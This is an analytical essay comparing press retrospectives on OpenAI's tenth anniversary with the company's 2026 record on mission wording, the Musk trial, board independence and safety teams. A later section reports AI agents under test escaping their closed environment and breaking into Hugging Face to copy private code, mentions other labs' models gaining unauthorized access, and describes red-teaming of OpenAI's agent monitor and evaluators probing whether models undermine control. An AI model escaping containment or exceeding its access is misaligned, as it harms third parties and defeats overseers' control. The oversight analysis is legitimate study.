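*10 Years of OpenAI* (Jindal, 2025), a newsletter from the Indian technology publication AIM, spreads the $1.4 trillion over eight years, an average of $175 billion a year. Even the $200 billion in revenue that Barclays forecasts for 2030 would only just exceed that, before staff and other expenses. Partners may finance part of the construction, and OpenAI may be able to delay or cancel some of it. Still, these figures support Flick's pessimism better than anything she says in the article.

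Steven Adler would still worry about OpenAI even if it became very rich. He worked on safety research there from 2020 to 2024 and was now a fellow at the Roots of Progress Institute. He pointed out that OpenAI says nobody should deploy superintelligence with today's understanding, and also says that building it is the company's top priority. He called this "a concerning combination of beliefs".

The two beliefs are compatible. A company can work towards a system it would not yet release if it assumes that the science of controlling it will be ready in time. Adler's worry makes most sense if that assumption fails. OpenAI would then have a system that by its own standards nobody should use, while investors waited for a return and competitors were about to finish their own systems. Adler himself said that competition would make it hard for OpenAI to keep its plans independent of its commercial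 interests, and that everyone needed to stop the race between laboratories from "driving us off a cliff".

His other criticism was that the nonprofit and for-profit boards shared members, which he called "a natural conflict". The article does not say how many they shared, but the overlap supports his point, since all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. A year later, two out of 11 Foundation directors had no seat on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a page by critics of the company.

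After quoting Adler, the magazine introduces Flick by saying that some people think OpenAI "could drive off that cliff". But Adler meant a disaster for everyone, while Flick meant the failure of one company. If OpenAI went bankrupt, the disaster Adler meant might become less likely because the race slowed down, or more likely because a less careful owner acquired its models.

### The shorter histories

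Few large newspapers or broadcasters, in English or other languages, appear to have published a retrospective. CNBC's piece was about the rivalry between Altman and Musk. Other news may have crowded out the anniversary. Platformer listed much of it in the same issue, including Disney's agreement to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, a presidential order against state AI laws and Time's choice of "The Architects of AI" as its Person of the Year. The French economics monthly Alternatives économiques published a four-page profile, *OpenAI, si puissant, si fragile* ("so powerful, so fragile"), but not until March 2026.

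Several outlets simply summarized Altman's post. In *OpenAI Has Achieved More Than I Dared To Dream Possible*, Rahul M (2025) called it "a deeply personal reflection", and Storyboard18's *Sam Altman on OpenAI a decade after its launch* went through the post's main points.

Five short histories went further. The longest, *OpenAI at 10* (2025), appeared on Storyboard18, an Indian site that covers marketing and media. TechRadar's *OpenAI celebrates 10 years of existence* (2025) concentrates on products, and The Decoder (2025) added a brief account of OpenAI's changing legal form to its report on Altman's post. Jindal's newsletter covers models, money and lawsuits. Malik's *Ten Years Of OpenAI In 10 Charts* (2025), written for the investors' site Stocktwits, measures OpenAI by its effect on business.

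| Piece | Mission | 2023 crisis | Safety departures | Recapitalization | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platformer | Growth has displaced it | A passing mention | Senior exits only, no safety reasons | One sentence | Serious consequences if OpenAI stays on course |
| Fast Company Middle East | Flick: abandoned | A passing mention | None | Overlapping boards only | Collapse or sale; or $200 billion revenue by 2030 |
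| TechRadar | Quoted from the Charter, not assessed | None | None | None | Likely to remain a key player |
| The Decoder | Stated; critics feared its dilution | None | None | A short outline | Altman's, on superintelligence |
| Storyboard18 | In tension with the need for capital | Two paragraphs | None | None | Courts and regulators will matter |
| Jindal | Stated, not assessed | Two paragraphs | Two exits, no reasons | One sentence | Altman's, on superintelligence |
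| Malik | Only in a quotation from Altman | One line | None | One line, misleading | Altman's, on superintelligence |

The seven pieces barely cover safety-related departures from OpenAI. Jindal names Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati among those who left in 2024 but does not say why they left. The Decoder mentions Jan Leike and Miles Brundage only as former executives who criticized the plan for a public benefit corporation. None of the pieces mentions the Superalignment team or the computing power that OpenAI had promised it. Fast Company Middle East came closest to the subject by interviewing Adler, but did not report why he had left.

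Storyboard18 and Jindal wrote the most about the 2023 crisis. Storyboard18 called it "a revealing stress test" of OpenAI's hybrid structure and said it showed that commercial pressure strained nonprofit governance. That reading is sensible, but the site credits it only to unnamed reports and analysts. Jindal writes that the board removed Altman "citing governance concerns", but the board cited his lack of candour. He also says the episode exposed a tension between "safety and speed", but the law firm that reviewed the dismissal found that concerns about product safety had not caused it. Neither Storyboard18 nor Jindal says what the directors accused Altman of.

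Storyboard18 discusses OpenAI's governance at length but leaves out the most recent change, the recapitalization of October 2025. It also describes OpenAI's reliance on Microsoft's cloud without adding that the exclusive arrangement had ended. Malik's timeline lists the recapitalization as "Converts to a for-profit entity". OpenAI had had a for-profit subsidiary since 2019. In October 2025 it removed the limits on investors' returns and changed that subsidiary's legal form, while the nonprofit remained in control. Malik's readers could easily think that OpenAI had kept investors out for ten years and that the nonprofit had then disappeared.

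Jindal writes of a "new nonprofit foundation", although the Foundation was the original nonprofit, renamed. The Decoder gave the best account, reporting that the nonprofit had kept control and that critics feared OpenAI would become a standard technology company. But it attributed the final agreement only to negotiations with Microsoft. None of the seven pieces mentions the attorneys general of California and Delaware or the conditions they set.

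The figures also differ. Jindal values OpenAI at $750 billion, without explaining the gap from the $500 billion that Taylor's figures had implied in late October. The revenue figures conflict less than they seem to. Barclays and Fortune estimated a year's revenue at $13 billion, while Jindal and Malik cite an annual rate of about $20 billion, which projects the latest sales over twelve months. For a fast-growing company, that rate is higher than revenue over the past year.

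A mistake about dates matters more to how one judges OpenAI. TechRadar quotes the 2018 Charter when describing the company's aims under Musk and Altman as co-chairs, and Newton lists the Charter's promise to help a rival among the "promises the company made when it was founded". By 2018 the founders had already given up on paying for the research through donations alone. OpenAI looks fairly constant, at least in its words, when judged by the Charter's mission, but much less so when judged by the original promise of research free from the need for financial returns, which Fast Company Middle East quoted correctly.

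In *Does AI serve society or shareholders*, Ebrahim found that OpenAI had dropped "safely" from its mission statement in a tax filing released in November 2025. None of the seven pieces mentions the change.

TechRadar asks in its headline how OpenAI has lived up to its promise of AGI that "benefits all of humanity", but the article never answers. It covers Nvidia's gift of a supercomputer in 2016, the launch of ChatGPT and Google's hurried response, then concludes that OpenAI will probably remain important. Strictly speaking, nobody could have answered the question, because the promise is about AGI and OpenAI had not announced that it had built any. But TechRadar could have asked whether the people and rules meant to secure that benefit were better able to do so than in 2015. The recapitalization six weeks earlier offered plenty of material for an answer.

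## How the anniversary judgments compare with OpenAI's record in 2026

A year is too short to settle most of what people said about OpenAI in December 2025. But some claims were about documents that already existed, and the events of 2026 severely tested others.

### The wording of the mission

Altman ended his anniversary post with OpenAI's mission, and Taylor had written six weeks earlier that OpenAI was still "dedicated to that same mission". Ebrahim questioned this in February 2026, after noticing that OpenAI had left "safely" out of the mission statement in its tax return for 2024. The return had been public since November, but the omission had attracted little attention.

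A US charity has to describe its mission or main activities on its yearly tax return, and the tax authority can use the description to judge whether it still deserves its exemption. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, compared the wording in OpenAI's nine returns:

| Return for | On safety | On money |
|---|---|---|
| 2016–2020 | "help the world build safe AI technology" | "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" |
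| 2021 | "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" | The same |
| 2022–2023 | As in 2021, plus AI that "safely benefits humanity" | The same |
| 2024 | Nothing | Nothing |

"Safely" therefore appeared in only two of the nine. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, wrote for Fortune that every earlier filing contained the word, but the list of wordings at the end of the article shows otherwise. The list also has six versions, which means five changes rather than the six in the title. Gioino's broader point still holds, because OpenAI mentioned safe AI in some form in every return until the one for 2024.

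Gioino quotes OpenAI's answer that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal". This seems to describe a much older change, because the 2018 Charter already used the short form of the mission. For several years OpenAI used the short form in public and a longer one on its tax returns, before using the short form for both. The mission without the word "safely" therefore predates the recapitalization, although Gioino's headline suggests that OpenAI invented it for that purpose.

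OpenAI dropped the founders' phrase about financial return at the same time, which got less attention. The phrase was still in its tax filing for 2023, four years after OpenAI began selling stakes to investors. Removing it made the filing more accurate, but also confirmed that OpenAI had given up part of its original purpose.

Ebrahim worries that the public will find it hard to hold the two boards accountable for safety if neither mission mentions it. The rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions partly meets this objection. But because the mission no longer includes the word "safely", a director could more easily make a sincere argument that humanity benefits from getting a powerful model sooner.

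### The founding promise in court

Flick thought OpenAI had given up its social responsibility. Musk went further in the spring of 2026, telling a jury in Oakland that Altman "stole a charity". Fortune (2026) reported that Musk's complaint had contained 26 claims, but that he dropped the fraud claims just before the trial and only two went ahead. These were breach of charitable trust, the allegation that OpenAI's leaders had misused money given for a charitable purpose, and unjust enrichment.

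Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (2026) reports the main arguments. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, said that after 2019 Altman and his colleagues had treated the nonprofit as a "shell" and moved its staff and intellectual property into the for-profit subsidiary. OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk had given his $38 million without conditions, so there was no trust to enforce, and that he too had supported creating a for-profit arm.

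The evidence about 2017 damages Musk's case more than it clears OpenAI. Musk wanted to control a for-profit OpenAI, so he is in a weak position to complain that it became one. But OpenAI made its 2015 promise to the public, which had no part in the private negotiations of 2017.

Altman's honesty became a central issue. "If you cannot trust him, if you don't believe him, they cannot win," Molo told the jurors, according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026). Sarah Eddy, for OpenAI, answered that every other important witness and all the documents supported Altman. Her claim does not fit the former directors' and executives' testimony about the 2023 crisis, though it may fairly describe the evidence about the founding.

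On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late, because they believed he had known about the conduct he complained of more than three years before he filed. Their verdict was advisory, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it. They answered only the questions about timing on the verdict form, The Decoder (2026) reported. They did not decide whether Microsoft had helped in any breach, or whether Musk's attempts to hire OpenAI's staff for a rival business should count against him, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

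OpenAI therefore won without a ruling that it had kept its promise. Musk insisted afterwards that only the date of the theft was in doubt, but the verdict does not support that either, because the jury never considered whether a theft had occurred.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, because the precedent would encourage people "to loot charities" (Washington Examiner, *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*). Fortune (2026) reported that the judge suggested he would struggle on appeal because the timing was a question of fact and the jury had substantial evidence for its answer.

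Musk has other cases. In July he won an order that could lead the California court to consider his antitrust claims against OpenAI and Microsoft, according to *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* (Swift and Wilts, 2026). In March 2027, a Texas jury will hear a separate suit in which two of his companies accuse OpenAI of conspiring with Apple to monopolize the chatbot market. Apple settled in September, according to *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (the Chinese news site 凤凰网, 2026). The Texas case is about competition and will not decide whether OpenAI betrayed its founders' promise.

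### Two directors out of eleven

Adler's complaint that the nonprofit and for-profit boards shared members still largely applies, since nine of the 11 directors sit on both. OpenAI had promised a second Foundation-only seat in addition to Zico Kolter's, and on 9 September 2026 it appointed Paul Christiano, who had led the early work on training AI from human preferences.

If the Foundation opposed the Group, those nine would have to overrule decisions they had made as Group directors. Christiano and Kolter can object and ask awkward questions, but they cannot outvote the nine. Two other directors who joined in July, the bank executives David Vélez and Robin Vince, sit on both boards. Not For Private Gain (2026) pointed out that their companies are large enough customers for OpenAI to feature on its website.

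The campaign's review also contains the best evidence that the Foundation has used its powers. Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, testified at Musk's trial that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that requests for more information had delayed other models and that the company had not resisted. His testimony shows that the committee could at least slow a launch. However, he gave no dates in the quoted passage, so both delays may have come before the recapitalization.

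The committee consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone on the Foundation's staff worked full time on overseeing the company. The Foundation had hired people to give away money but had not appointed a chief executive. The campaign wrote this shortly before Christiano joined, but adding one director does little to address the shortage of staff.

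In October another group of critics graded OpenAI's first year under the new terms in *OpenAI Report Card*. They had told Bonta in May that the board structure lacked safeguards for independent oversight. They concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". That is a reasonable reading of two directors out of 11. Their complaint that OpenAI appointed Christiano "at the last minute" is unreasonable, because OpenAI still had seven weeks left.

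The critics also pointed to personal investments disclosed during the trial. Altman held stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that did business with OpenAI. He, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all held shares in the chip company Cerebras when OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with it, about two months after the agreement with California. The holdings establish a conflict of interest. Whether this was self-dealing, as the critics say, also depends on who took part in the decision and whether OpenAI got a fair price. The House Oversight Committee has opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to examine Altman's dealings before any share listing.

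### Growth, safety and the Hugging Face incident

Newton had no figures on safety staff or postponed releases to support his view that OpenAI put growth first. Some of the missing evidence came out in 2026, and while some of it supports his view, some counts against it.

In February OpenAI confirmed that it had disbanded its Mission Alignment team after 16 months and moved the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, to a new post, according to *OpenAI 2024-2025* (2026). The critics' report card adds that OpenAI closed its Preparedness team shortly before a serious incident in July. The report card says in one place that OpenAI has dissolved four safety groups since the restructuring, and in another that the four closures happened over about two years. The longer period is correct, because Superalignment and AGI Readiness both ended in 2024.

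A team's work can continue after the team is closed, and Simo had argued that every team should be responsible for safety. But that arrangement requires someone to notice when it is failing, and nobody at OpenAI did so in time in the summer of 2026.

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their closed environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Not For Private Gain, drawing largely on OpenAI's own disclosures, reports that around 700 agents took part over a weekend and copied some of the platform's private code. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June but advised that stopping the tests "was not required". They resumed testing on 7 July, after the agents had crashed an internal server. OpenAI took a week to realize that its own agents were behind the attack, and did so only after Hugging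 Face had made the attack public.

Commercial pressure is not the obvious explanation. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, which is part of safety work. Models from Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Still, a more cautious company might have stopped on 27 June. Outsiders do not know whether OpenAI kept going because it was in a hurry or because its staff misjudged what they saw.

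The incident also exposed a gap in Altman's case for iterative deployment, which relies on lessons learned after release, because these agents did their damage before release. For the same reason, the safety committee's power to halt a launch would not have helped. The committee also oversees how OpenAI develops its models, but the public does not know whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings.

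California's attorney general is investigating the incident. On 14 October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, according to the report card. Officials are taking the matter seriously, but these inquiries are not findings of wrongdoing.

OpenAI responded on 18 August by announcing new safeguards and saying it would slow its training in the meantime, although it restarted its largest training run ten days later. By then it was preparing Astra, a model whose hacking ability it classed as "critical", the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had promised to review the framework at least once a year, but had last updated it in April 2025. The framework did not yet specify safeguards for a critical model, so OpenAI had to improvise them.

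OpenAI also let outsiders test the system it uses to monitor its own agents. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) report that two researchers spent three weeks testing it and found several new weaknesses in the system as it stood on 21 July. OpenAI was already changing the system, and wrote in October that it now monitored every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

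Altman went further on 12 September, promising independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems, after Anthropic had made a similar pledge. Ten days later, OpenAI published principles for this work that allow time to fix problems before evaluators publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI named four participating organizations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November.

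Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months inside OpenAI, looking for signs that its models try to undermine the company's control over them (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce will spend six weeks on site examining how well OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behaviour (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Goodfire will study what happens inside the models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

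None of the four will work quite like an employee. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of them seemed able to talk to staff and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what staff tell it only if OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may tell readers when OpenAI has refused.

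OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but said the programme did not meet Altman's commitment. Both judgments seem right. Outsiders will be able to check some safety claims that Newton had to take on trust, but OpenAI still has a large say in whom they may speak to.

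Altman has also ruled out listing OpenAI's shares in 2026, on safety grounds. This is evidence against Newton's judgment, since a listing would bring in money the company badly needs. But the decision only delays a listing. Not For Private Gain wrote in September that OpenAI was reportedly planning to list in 2027 or sooner, and asked the company to confirm that the Foundation would keep its power to appoint directors and that the safety committee would keep its rights. Those powers will matter more after a listing, because new shareholders will expect growth every quarter.

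### The forecasts after one year

Altman's forecast of superintelligence within ten years looks stronger than it did at the anniversary. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, published on 26 October 2026, announced discoveries of a kind the company had not expected until 2028. Its models had proved the Kakeya conjecture, a famous problem about how little space a shape can fill if it contains a needle pointing in every direction. They had also disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption in computer science about how long certain logic problems must take to solve.

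OpenAI had been about two years too cautious, at least in mathematics. But proofs in mathematics are either right or wrong, and superintelligence would have to far exceed people across intellectual work in general. OpenAI called the new manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and asked outside experts to organize groups to understand them. Faster progress also makes Adler's worry about uncontrolled superintelligence more pressing, since OpenAI failed to contain much weaker systems in July.

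Revenue has also grown faster than expected. Steady growth from $13 billion in 2025 to the $200 billion that Barclays forecast for 2030 would put revenue at about $22 billion in 2026. One estimate for 2026 is $50 billion. Even if that is an annual rate based on recent months, OpenAI is probably ahead of that pace, and from $50 billion it would need to grow by about 41% a year to reach $200 billion in 2030. But $50 billion is less than a third of the $175 billion a year in infrastructure spending that Jindal's figures implied.

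Flick predicted that OpenAI would collapse or be bought within ten years, so she may still be right. Investors did not expect this in 2026. The Foundation's stake, worth about $130 billion at the recapitalization, was worth close to $200 billion by September. A listed company can still collapse, but if OpenAI lists its shares and stays independent, that will be an outcome Flick did not consider.
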